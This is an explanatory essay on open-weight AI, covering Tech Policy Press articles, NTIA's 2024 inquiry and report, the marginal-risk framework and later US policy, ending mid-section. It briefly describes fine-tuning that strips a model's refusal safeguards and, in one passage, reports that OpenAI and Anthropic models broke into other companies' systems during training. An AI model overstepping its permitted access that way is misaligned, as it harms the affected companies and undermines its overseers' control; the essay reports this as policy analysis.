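# Tech Policy Press on open-weight AI and the NTIA's 2024 inquiry

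## The publication, the meaning of open weights, and the NTIA inquiry

Tech Policy Press is a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy. Since 2023 its podcast guests and outside contributors have argued over open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, run and adapt because the developer has published the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, held a public inquiry into such models and advised against restricting them for the time being. A developer cannot reverse the release of a model's weights. Supporters of release fear that without it a few companies will control the technology and escape outside scrutiny. Opponents worry about what malicious users could do with a capable model that nobody supervises.

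### The publication and its contributors

Justin Hendrix and Bryan Jones founded Tech Policy Press and provided much of its initial funding. Hendrix is chief executive and editor, and Jones chairs the board. The publication has since taken grants from foundations including Knight, MacArthur and Ford, and states that donors do not influence its editorial judgments. Hendrix previously ran NYC Media Lab and worked for more than a decade at *The Economist*, according to his Tech Policy Press profile. The publication lists concentration of power first among its concerns, so a dispute over which companies control AI models falls well within its interests.

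Tech Policy Press's staff journalists report news, and Hendrix interviews guests on its podcast, *The Sunday Show*. In one episode, *The Societal Impacts of Foundation Models, and Access to Data for Researchers* (Hendrix, 2024), he spoke to Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who had just written a paper on open models with several colleagues. Hendrix has the byline, but the claims Kapoor and Bommasani make in the episode are their own.

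Outside contributors write the signed articles. In its guidelines, Tech Policy Press divides these into analysis, which explains a policy development and the evidence on it, and perspective, which argues for what somebody should do. Contributors are unpaid and must disclose any affiliation or funding that bears on their subject, though a conflict of interest does not automatically rule a piece out. The editors choose what to run and edit it for accuracy and style, but under the guidelines the views are the author's and not necessarily those of the publication, its board or its masthead. Two articles that contradict each other therefore don't indicate a change in the publication's position.

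### What a developer releases

Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, is one example of what "open" can mean. The model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs large amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights until the model's responses come close to what the developer wants. The weights then determine what the model produces for any given input. NTIA (2024) explained when it opened its inquiry that a person who has the weights does not need to train a model from scratch, which is by far the most expensive part of the work.

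That person can also continue training the model from where the developer stopped, which is called fine-tuning. A hospital might fine-tune Llama 2 on well-written clinical summaries to make it better at summarising patient notes. But Meta's safeguards, such as the model's refusal of certain requests, also come from training and are stored in the weights, so somebody who fine-tunes the model on examples of complying with such requests can weaken or remove them. NTIA mentioned both uses in the same sentence of its announcement, and it is hard to see how a developer could allow the first without the second.

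Meta published the weights of Llama 2, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy that Meta neither sees nor controls. If Meta had kept the model closed, as OpenAI does with GPT-4, users would have to send their requests to Meta's computers, and Meta could log the requests, block accounts, or alter the model overnight.

Llama 2 is only partly open. *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics* (Paris, Guo and Moon, 2025) places it among the models whose developers published the weights but withheld the training code and data. Outsiders can test and modify Llama 2, but they cannot rebuild it or look up which texts it was trained on. To make it open-source AI in the stricter sense, Meta would have to release the training code and either the data or a detailed account of it, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share the model. The Allen Institute for AI published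 the weights, code and data for its OLMo models. BLOOM's developers also made its components available, but under a licence that forbids certain uses.

Critics use the term "open-washing" for calling a model open while withholding what the label implies. The distinction matters because weights alone are enough for most kinds of misuse, while some of the advertised benefits of openness also require other components, such as the training data. Paris and colleagues give the example of copyright disputes, where whether openness helps depends mainly on whether the training data is available. A release like Llama 2's doesn't include it.

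### The inquiry, from executive order to public comment

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 directed the Commerce Secretary, acting through NTIA and in consultation with the Secretary of State, to ask the public about the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. The Commerce Secretary was then to send the president a report with policy recommendations. The department had until July 2024, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2024).

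The order covered only what it called dual-use foundation models. Its definition, which appears in NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the agency's request for comment, has five conditions:

- The developer trained the model on broad data.
- The training generally used self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts.
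- The model has at least tens of billions of parameters, which for this purpose are its weights.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.

The largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, passes the size test, but it is much more doubtful that it was ever good enough at anything dangerous to meet the last condition. The words about easy modification matter a great deal for open weights because they cover what a model could do after fine-tuning as well as how it behaves at release. NTIA said it also wanted to hear about models outside the definition.

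Public engagement began on 13 December 2023, when Alan Davidson, the assistant secretary who ran NTIA, spoke at an event in Washington hosted by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models*, Davidson (2023) put "open source" in air quotes, explaining that what people call open-source AI is very different from open-source software. He repeated a venture capitalist's line that "You don't open source the Manhattan Project" and called it perhaps extreme, but he also raised the worry that a few players would control access to the most important models. He said this need not be "an either-or debate", and was already looking for a policy that would allow both safety and broad access, though the agency had hardly started collecting evidence.

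NTIA announced its request for comment on 21 February 2024. The Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, published the notice on 26 February, with comments due by 27 March. The notice opened by summarizing the arguments on each side. Open models could help small businesses and academics and let outside experts examine the technology. But nobody monitors how people use them, which might make it easier to produce non-consensual intimate images or run disinformation campaigns, and fine-tuning them required less and less computing power.

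Nine numbered questions followed, most of them in several parts. In the first, on definitions, NTIA asked how widely weights must circulate before they count as "widely available", and suggested 10,000 entities and one million as possible thresholds. It also asked how long open models take to match closed ones. The answer affects what a restriction could achieve, because a rule that applies only to some developers gains little time if the gap is short.

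In its next two questions, NTIA asked how the risks of open weights compared with those of closed models and of other software and information sources, and what benefits open weights offered that closed models did not. It then asked which other components, if released alongside the weights, would change these risks or benefits.

On the technical side, the agency asked whether anyone can regain control of weights that are already public, at what cost and how reliably. Other questions covered licences, competition and who should govern releases, including whether hosting services such as Hugging Face and GitHub should refuse models that fail some safety standard. The eighth question concerned planning under uncertainty. The executive order used a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training to identify the most powerful models, and NTIA asked whether such a figure would remain a useful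 guide to risk. In the ninth, it invited any other comments.

NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments, all of them public. NTIA said in its eventual report that it based its findings largely on these comments and on its wider outreach, which included two public events.

### Four submissions

The four submissions show how far apart the positions were and where they were closer than they first appear, but four out of 332 is too few to show how opinion was divided overall.

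On 25 March, 23 organisations and 24 academics sent Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo a letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). The organisations included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla, Creative Commons and the R Street Institute, which often disagree about regulation. The signatories agreed that open models bring significant benefits which policy should protect. They wanted policy to rest on clear evidence of marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what closed models and older tools already make possible. For example, anyone who claims that open models help disinformation campaigns should compare them with a closed image generator such as DALL-E 3 and with Photoshop. The signatories preferred enforcing specific laws against specific harms to broad limits on publishing weights, especially export controls, which another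 part of the Commerce Department was then considering. They also doubted that training compute was a good proxy for danger, in effect answering "no" to NTIA's question about the threshold.

The letter includes an easily missed concession: "We do not claim that openness is always beneficial". I also find one of its arguments weaker than the rest.

Its signatories suggested that courts might treat the publication of weights as protected speech, as one federal appeals court did with encryption source code in 2000. That court reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas. Programmers do not read a file of Llama 2's weights to exchange ideas, so the precedent may not cover weights.

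Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024) made the same central demand as the letter. In it, scholars from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI and other institutions urged policymakers to amplify the benefits of open models while further assessing their marginal risks. The full text names search engines as one of the existing technologies that belong in the comparison (Stanford HAI, 2024). The agreement with the letter is not independent confirmation, because four Stanford academics signed the letter and its passage on marginal risk cites a paper from a Stanford research centre.

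Four civil rights and policy organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), focused on harms that automated systems already cause. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Coalition Comments to NTIA on Open-Source AI Systems* (2024) describes tenant-screening programs that attach one person's eviction record to someone else with a similar name. It also describes PATTERN, a tool the federal prison service uses to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. PATTERN's developers built it on data about rearrests and returns to custody, which in the coalition's view reflect biased policing more than crime. Critics could make that objection because they knew what data the developers had used, so the example supports openness but also shows the limits of releasing weights alone.

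The coalition asked NTIA to treat openness as a matter of degree, and to specify each time which components a developer had released and what outsiders could do with them. It also insisted that openness should not become a way around the law. An employer can discriminate when screening job applicants with either an open or a closed model, and the coalition wanted the same audits for both. One member, the National Fair Housing Alliance, had also signed the letter to Raimondo, so the two positions were evidently compatible.

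The Center for AI Policy took a different position from all of these. Lau and Tolentino (2024) reported in Tech Policy Press's *April 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the group had drafted a model law against catastrophic AI risks, which would create a new federal agency and expand the White House's emergency powers. In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the center mainly recommends that the government get better at forecasting when highly capable AI might arrive and prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

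That second recommendation is narrower than a ban on open weights, and the letter's signatories had themselves allowed that openness sometimes makes risks worse. Much of the disagreement is about timing and the burden of proof. The signatories wanted evidence of added risk before any restriction. Waiting looks reckless to people who think the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe and who know that nobody can recall published weights. But a government that restricts models in advance needs some way to tell which ones are high-risk, and the signatories had good reason to doubt that a count of computing operations would identify them.

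### How Tech Policy Press and other media covered the question

Tech Policy Press noted the inquiry in its monthly roundups of US policy. *February 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Tolentino, 2024) gave the request for comment a short entry in a list of open consultations, with the 27 March deadline. Lau and Tolentino worked for Freedman Consulting, a firm that advises foundations and nonprofits, so this news item, too, came from outside the newsroom. Two members of the publication's staff joined them in writing *July 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2024), which summed up the conclusions of NTIA's report in one sentence, quoting the agency's phrase "cautious yet optimistic path".

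In *NTIA's Balanced Approach*, a fuller treatment published on 18 September 2024, Cody Venzke (2024) praised the agency for choosing to monitor open models rather than restrict them, and argued that the government should regulate harmful uses instead of publication. Venzke was a senior policy counsel at the ACLU, which had co-signed the civil rights coalition's comment; his affiliation appears at the top of the article. The article is a good guide to how one participant received the result, but it is not Tech Policy Press's own verdict on the inquiry.

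Paris and colleagues studied how larger outlets covered the same subject and presented their work at a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society. They searched six newspapers for articles on AI openness published between January 2020 and March 2025, and kept the 223 with at least one sentence wholly about the topic. Of these, 65 came from *Le Monde*, 54 from *China Daily*, 45 from *The Wall Street Journal*, 32 from *The New York Times*, 22 from *The Washington Post* and 5 from *USA Today*. The first author read every article in full, coded the passages on openness and grouped the codes into themes.

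Only 16 of the articles were published before June 2023. Coverage grew as companies released models such as Llama 2, and jumped after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Most of it was brief, and only about a quarter of the articles were entirely about openness (30) or gave it a major part (25). The researchers found inaccurate terminology, misleading information, and a habit of presenting models as simply open or closed. They also found that the discussion centered on a handful of models and that newspapers differed considerably in their coverage.

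The study is better evidence about those six papers than about three countries. It covers only one paper each from France and China, and the researchers picked *China Daily* partly because the person doing the reading knew only French and English. Tech Policy Press was not in the sample. Its items on the inquiry handle terminology well. Both roundups refer to model weights rather than open-source AI, and Venzke explains that openness comes in degrees. But the roundup entries are short and stay close to NTIA's own wording, which leaves little room for error. Venzke is a specialist writing for readers who already follow technology policy, which is easier than explaining Llama 2 to the readers of *USA Today*.

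## Marginal risk in the April 2024 podcast and the July 2024 report

Hendrix released his episode with Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani on 14 April 2024, less than three weeks after NTIA's deadline for comments. The interview was about a paper by 25 authors, led by Kapoor and Bommasani. NTIA quoted the paper's definition of marginal risk in its July report.

### What sets open models apart

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones:

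- More people can get hold of them. A developer may limit who can download the weights, but such limits are hard to enforce. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers, and the weights soon leaked.
- Users can customize them more freely. Some developers of closed models also offer fine-tuning, but they decide how it works and what it costs.
- Users can run them on their own hardware, so a hospital need not send patient records to the developer.
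- The developer cannot withdraw them. It can ask hosting services to stop distributing the weights, but existing copies remain.
- The developer cannot normally see or moderate what people do with them. Hosting services do know which models their customers run, which leaves some room for monitoring there.

The authors judge the risks that follow from these properties by marginal risk, as in the letter to Raimondo. A model that only repeats Wikipedia's information on a virus, for example, adds very little risk. Some of the same authors had already called marginal risk the critical question in a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), and found the evidence on it "quite limited".

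### The six steps, and one example worked through

The authors adapted their framework from threat modeling in computer security. One of their two worked examples is digitally altered intimate imagery, meaning sexually explicit pictures of a real person made without consent.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out. Here it is mostly individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who target people they know as well as public figures.
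2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this purpose, and later face-swapping tools. One Telegram bot that relied on such older techniques produced over 100,000 sexualized images of women.
3. Examine the existing defenses. The software runs on ordinary computers and has spread widely, but social media platforms can remove the images. A nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates takedowns across platforms.
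4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Somebody can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and once that version circulates, using it takes much less skill than Photoshop. Developers of closed models can block such requests, while users of open models easily get around the safeguards. The authors cite several real incidents.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many image models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so the authors think it generally infeasible to stop them spreading. They favor cracking down on versions tailored for abuse and on the distribution of the images. Legislators have proposed penalties, but these may not reach anonymous or encrypted channels.
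6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models had robust safeguards, the existing ones would stay in use, and abusers can move to smaller platforms or the dark web.

The authors conclude that open models pose considerable marginal risk here and that plausible defenses look hard.

The authors reached a different conclusion about their other example, automated detection of software vulnerabilities, where they rated the marginal risk as low. Attackers already had free tools, defenders could use the same models, and the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open ones. In a small demonstration, ChatGPT and Llama 2 found the same flaw in some code. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers. Open models have become far more capable since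 then, so anyone who wanted to rely on the assessment would need to redo it first.

Kapoor and colleagues also graded seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. The exception was a 2023 study by Thiel and colleagues of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. They measured the baseline (less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they analyzed was photorealistic and computer-generated) and showed that most of the generated material came from Stable Diffusion, an open model. Gopal and colleagues clearly described how untrained people might obtain a pandemic pathogen with a model's help, but did not compare this with what the same people could find on the internet. Musser showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not analyze the cost of distributing it, which is probably higher.

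This was a demanding test for the studies, some of which never set out to compare open and closed models, and the authors stress that an incomplete assessment is not necessarily flawed. Several of the graders worked for organizations that release or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. The authors explain every mark in an appendix, so readers can check the grading.

### How NTIA applied the comparison

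Alan Davidson had adopted the comparison at NTIA before the comment period closed. Davidson (2024), in *National Security and Open Weight Models*, a speech at a Washington think tank on 21 March, said the government needed to measure the risks of open weights against those from closed models and from information already widely available. Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a co-author of the paper, sat on the panel that followed. Skowron was worried about "bundling all the risks together", because each risk has its own baseline and remedies, according to the transcript, CSIS's *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy* (2024).

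NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published on 30 July 2024, counts a risk or benefit as marginal only if it meets three conditions. It must differ in size between open and closed models. It must be greater than the risk or benefit from non-AI technology or from AI models too small to meet the executive order's definition. And it must come from future open models, beyond the risk or benefit from those already released. This last condition matters mainly for restrictions.

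On public safety, NTIA found that no model then available, open or closed, gave people more help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. Information may not be the main obstacle, because a would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA was more worried about future models, especially ones trained on confidential or specialized data. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear and thought open models might help attackers most in the near term with phishing and other deception. It weighed these risks against the value of open models to defenders, auditors and safety researchers.

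The evidence of societal harm was much stronger. NTIA concluded that open models increase the marginal risk of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, mainly because people can produce so much of it so quickly that platforms and police cannot keep up. Open models looked less distinct from closed ones as a source of political deepfakes and disinformation. The January 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden used a proprietary voice-cloning model, and some researchers argued that distribution limits a disinformation campaign more than the cost of writing does.

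The finding on abusive images is hard to reconcile with NTIA's own conditions. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the models behind those images, has 860 million parameters, far below NTIA's cutoff of 10 billion. A harm that small models already cause should not count as marginal under the second condition. NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating from models outside its remit. It later used the small size of these models as an argument against restrictions, since a rule for very large models would miss the ones that people were using to abuse others.

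NTIA expected open weights to help competition more among companies that build applications than among those that train the most advanced models, where computing power remains the constraint. It also warned that open weights could make the market look more competitive than it was. It expected open weights to give researchers the access they need for most useful testing, although exhaustive tests require more than the weights.

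NTIA feared that rival states could adapt open American models for military use without paying to train their own, which would undercut US controls on chip exports. But open American models might also win users abroad who would otherwise choose a rival's. An example from OpenAI's comment supports both sides. OpenAI had disrupted state-affiliated hackers who were using ChatGPT, which it could do partly because the model was closed. But as NTIA pointed out, the hackers had chosen a closed model even though open ones were available.

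The agency could not say whether the marginal risks of open models outweighed the benefits overall.

### The options and the plan

One of the three policies NTIA weighed was restricting weights, for instance through bans, export controls, licensing or staged release. This might keep dangerous capabilities from some attackers, but it would hamper research, could push developers abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. NTIA also noted the free-speech argument against restrictions, which remains unsettled. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime.

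At the other extreme, the government could leave developers alone or promote openness through subsidies and procurement. This would burden developers least, but officials would learn less about emerging risks and could do less about them.

NTIA chose to monitor and advised against restricting weights "at this time", saying the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Davidson told Axios that day (*NTIA head weighs in on the open source debate*, 2024) that the government could not yet measure the marginal risk of open systems very precisely. He called the approach "monitor, but not mandate" and allowed that requirements might become necessary later. The report was already a little firmer, since it recommended making audits and disclosures mandatory where appropriate.

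Under the three-step plan, the government would collect evidence by standardizing audits, funding research and testing leading closed models, whose abilities usually reappear in open models months or years later. It would also keep a portfolio of specific risks, each with indicators, thresholds and possible responses.

Officials would then evaluate that evidence. A central measure was the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time between when a capability appears in leading closed models and when it appears in open ones. The agency warned against relying on size alone when deciding which models to watch. Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small for the executive order's definition, yet it beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

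If a risk crossed its threshold, so that marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits, the government would act. It might restrict the weights or intervene elsewhere, for example with better phishing filters or controls on physical materials. An appendix includes an illustrative grid for weapons, which is the report's clearest statement of what might justify a restriction. The grid's two axes are the training a person would need to build a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to none, and how hard the materials are to get. If somebody with a relevant master's degree could succeed using materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it took a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, they would do nothing.

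### Is it safe to wait for evidence?

Neither Kapoor and colleagues nor NTIA made the mistake of calling open models safe because evidence of harm was lacking, but in practice their position lets releases continue while researchers look for that evidence. The paper contains three complete assessments, if one counts the two worked examples and the study by Thiel and colleagues. Two of the three found substantial added risk, both involving abusive images, which are common enough for researchers to count. Biological attacks are too rare for that, so the worry remains that the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe.

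Kapoor and colleagues answer part of this objection. They want governments to fund independent research into the risks and to consider further intervention once it shows a significant marginal risk. They also concede that their framework cannot account for unforeseen dangers and does not weigh risks against benefits, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model.

They also left out AI takeover scenarios, which they called speculative. NTIA likewise did not discuss loss of control in any depth, because it thought AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were too limited in 2024. That judgment has not held up. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report based largely on American media, OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems during training. Those were closed models,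 but the incidents show that both assessments left out a category of risk.

Waiting to restrict open-weight models is riskier because a release can't be undone, while a government can lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary. NTIA accepted that releases are irreversible and warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the models were out. It proposed watching closed models for early warning, and added that a ban would cut off much of the evidence the government needed.

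I find this answer reasonable only if open models lag comparable closed ones by long enough for the government to act, and if somebody is watching for new risks in that time. In a submission to the inquiry, Withers (2024) suggested that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag. If the lag is only a few months, an agency would have to notice a new capability, assess it and impose a rule in less time than NTIA's own inquiry took. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively, though Davidson thought the country could build the necessary capabilities "fairly quickly".

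The comparison is also weak because its baseline moves. Suppose each new open model raises the expected damage from some kind of misuse by 5% over the previous one. Each release looks minor, but after twenty of them the expected damage is more than two and a half times what it was. NTIA's third condition makes this growth easy to miss because it compares future open models with those already released. The agency did say that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. NTIA's weapons grid is a better safeguard because it depends on what a person can do with a model's help, however small the latest improvement was.

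The baseline set by closed models can also change. If their safeguards improve, an unchanged open model looks riskier by comparison, and if they fail, it looks safer. A letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe, since attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the outcome, but Kapoor and colleagues made a similar point in 2024 when they urged analysts to test closed models' safeguards before assuming that they work. Still, the developer of a closed model can repair a weak safeguard.

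### After the executive order

Davidson told Axios he hoped the approach would last because it had bipartisan support. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The advice against restricting weights survived because the new administration did not want to restrict them either.

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House was much more enthusiastic about open models than NTIA had been. It let developers decide whether to release weights and saw strategic value in American open models becoming global standards. It also asked NTIA to help promote their use among small and medium-sized businesses. This is close to the option of promoting openness that NTIA had rejected a year earlier.

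The government has built parts of the proposed monitoring. The Action Plan assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. In September 2025 the center published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. In June 2026 Trump signed an order allowing the government to examine certain models in the 30 days before release. But in August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the resulting review would leave out open models. The review is voluntary and, according to Xinhua, covers closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities.

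Testing those closed models is close to the early warning NTIA wanted. The warning is useful only if officials have decided how to respond to an open model that is about to catch up, and outsiders cannot tell whether they have. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Xinhua added that exempt open models might face review later if they achieved a breakthrough in capability. A review after the developer had published the weights would be too late for the one measure that NTIA said works only in advance.

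## Whether open models reduce the power of large AI companies

In its 2024 report, NTIA expected open weights to help companies that build applications more than companies that train the most advanced models. Four articles that Tech Policy Press published between June 2023 and July 2026 discuss in more detail who gains and who loses. Their authors disagree, partly because they look for power in different places.

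### An open product in a concentrated market

In *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from ‘Big Tech’?*, Slater and Masiello (2023) answer that it depends. They run Proteus Strategies, a technology policy consultancy, and Slater previously helped build Google's public policy team.

The precedents come from ordinary software. Firefox, Mozilla's open-source browser, gave people another choice and helped advance the market, but a few browsers still have most of the users. Android is open source, yet Google keeps considerable control over its development, and governments have pursued antitrust claims against the company. So an open product can lose to a large company's product, or it can help a large company dominate.

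A programmer can rewrite any line of Firefox, but somebody who adapts Meta's LLaMA remains constrained by the choices Meta made when it trained the model. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) repeats this concern and reports that about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on the hosting service Hugging Face, account for nearly half of its downloads. A few developers' choices therefore end up in many products.

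Training a new model avoids this problem. Slater and Masiello's example is BLOOM, which can write in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. It trained for 117 days on a supercomputer run by French research institutions, using a computing grant worth about €3 million. More than 1,000 researchers had also worked on the project for a year, so the grant was only part of the cost. Slater and Masiello admitted that this was far from a startup in a garage, and that BLOOM's creators did not build it for the kind of use commercial models get.

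Their figures for commercial models are now out of date. In 2023 they cited reports that GPT-3 had cost over $4 million to train and GPT-4 over $100 million, and an estimate that ChatGPT cost $700,000 a day to run. In late 2025, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) cited an estimate of $520 billion for that year's investment in AI infrastructure.

Slater and Masiello wanted governments to support open datasets, especially in languages other than English, and to consider paying for public computing power or even a public model. They also wanted rules that small developers could afford to follow. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) develop the proposal for public computing power and models in *If open source is to win, it must go public*. They argue that open models need someone to run, refine and oversee them, and that public institutions should do this because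 few others can afford it.

Slater and Masiello thought much depended on whether smaller developers could make models good enough for most purposes. If they could, a large company's lead in the most advanced models might not matter much.

### Who makes the models that people download

Two and a half years later, Kaffee and Longpre (2025) argued in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* that power over open models had already moved away from American companies. Their evidence is download records from Hugging Face, where Kaffee leads EU policy work. Longpre is a doctoral candidate at MIT.

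The underlying paper, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), analyzes weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. It counts each user at most once a day per model and excludes models with fewer than 200 total downloads. Four of its nine authors work for Hugging Face, which gave them better records than the public gets.

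Automated software also keeps downloading some old models long after people have stopped using them. One popular program, for instance, fetches a small Meta model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test their code. The researchers therefore counted a download only if it came within a year of the model's creation.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads. Their share then fell sharply, first because hobbyists and online communities adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion in thousands of ways, and later because of Chinese companies. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team alone accounted for 14%, and concentration had started to rise again.

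Both national shares are smaller than those of unaffiliated users (33.8%) and international or online organizations (23.8%). These figures may make power look more dispersed than it is, because some of the most popular international or online organizations mainly convert other developers' models into formats that run well on ordinary computers. One of them, lmstudio-community, has 16.4% of recent downloads in the ranking. A converted copy of a Qwen model apparently counts toward the converting group's share, not Alibaba's. As Kaffee and Longpre point out, the group decides which models are practical for ordinary users, but Alibaba decided how the Qwen model was trained.

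Download counts are also a weak measure of use. A student who opens a model once counts as much as a company that installs it to serve a million customers, and people who use an open model through somebody else's service do not need to download it. The records exclude closed models, so although they can show that American companies lost ground among open models, they cannot support Kaffee and Longpre's larger claim that the real contest for influence is in the open ecosystem.

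The Chinese lead is also uneven. In April 2026, *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that adoption of two large American models, GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 3 Super, was about 17–20 times the benchmark for their size, while adoption of DeepSeek V3.2 was well below the benchmark for its size.

For anyone who hopes to escape a developer's choices, the paper's most worrying result is that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% by 2025. Users knew less about what had gone into the models, although they had more of them to choose from.

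### Open weights measured against open source

Jasser (2026), in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, thinks openness gets its value from this lost information. Jasser, a professor at Rollins College, calls a model open source only if its architecture, training code, weights and training data are all public, under licences that let anyone use, change and redistribute them.

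This is stricter than the Open Source Initiative's 2024 Open Source AI Definition, which accepts a detailed description of the data instead of the data itself.

The article's main example is Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When the article appeared on 25 July 2026, people could use K3 only through Moonshot's service, so it was not yet even open-weight. Moonshot released the weights two days later, and K3 now meets at most two of the four criteria:

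- **Architecture:** Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's description page, explains the design and links to a full report.
- **Weights:** Anyone can download them.
- **Training code:** Moonshot published three pieces of its training infrastructure, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. That is more than Jasser expected but less than the complete code.
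- **Training data:** NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* page lists its size and the methods of collecting and labelling it as undisclosed.

The licence also fails Jasser's test. Jasser had expected a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, but the programmer Simon Willison found that the terms were more restrictive. A business that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot can therefore decide which large cloud companies may sell its model, a kind of control that people often expect open weights to take away from a developer.

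The charge of open-washing fits Moonshot less well. Willison notes that the company consistently writes "open weight" in its own materials. The description of K3 as open-source came from Lv's headline.

The Allen Institute's OLMo meets every criterion. With Olmo 3, the institute released even the intermediate versions and training logs, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post from inside the project. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry confirms that the data for version 3.1 is available and lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use and modification. But the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, and K3 has nearly 90 times as many. Neither model offers both the greatest capability and full access to the training data.

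To illustrate the problem with missing data, Jasser asked the Kimi app about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest, and it refused to answer. When Jasser asked K3 to build an educational app about major protests in history, the result included the Peasants' Revolt and the Arab Spring but nothing from China. Jasser ran each test once and used Moonshot's app, which may filter out answers that the model itself would give.

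With the weights, outsiders can check what K3 leaves out, but they cannot tell whether Moonshot removed those events from the training data or suppressed them later. Jasser adds that removing a model's refusals cannot restore history it never learned. Further training on history books might, though somebody would first have to notice the gap. Slater and Masiello made the same point about LLaMA, that users may inherit the choices built into a model, and here those choices include a government's preferences.

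### A third of the work for 4% of the money

Raffi Krikorian (2026), chief technology officer of Mozilla, writes in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that open models "do about a third of the world's AI work" and collect about 4% of the money. Both numbers come from Mozilla's own *State of Open Source AI* report, and Mozilla also presented them together when it announced the report.

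*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that open models accounted for about a third of the tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of different models. The paper's authors work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z.

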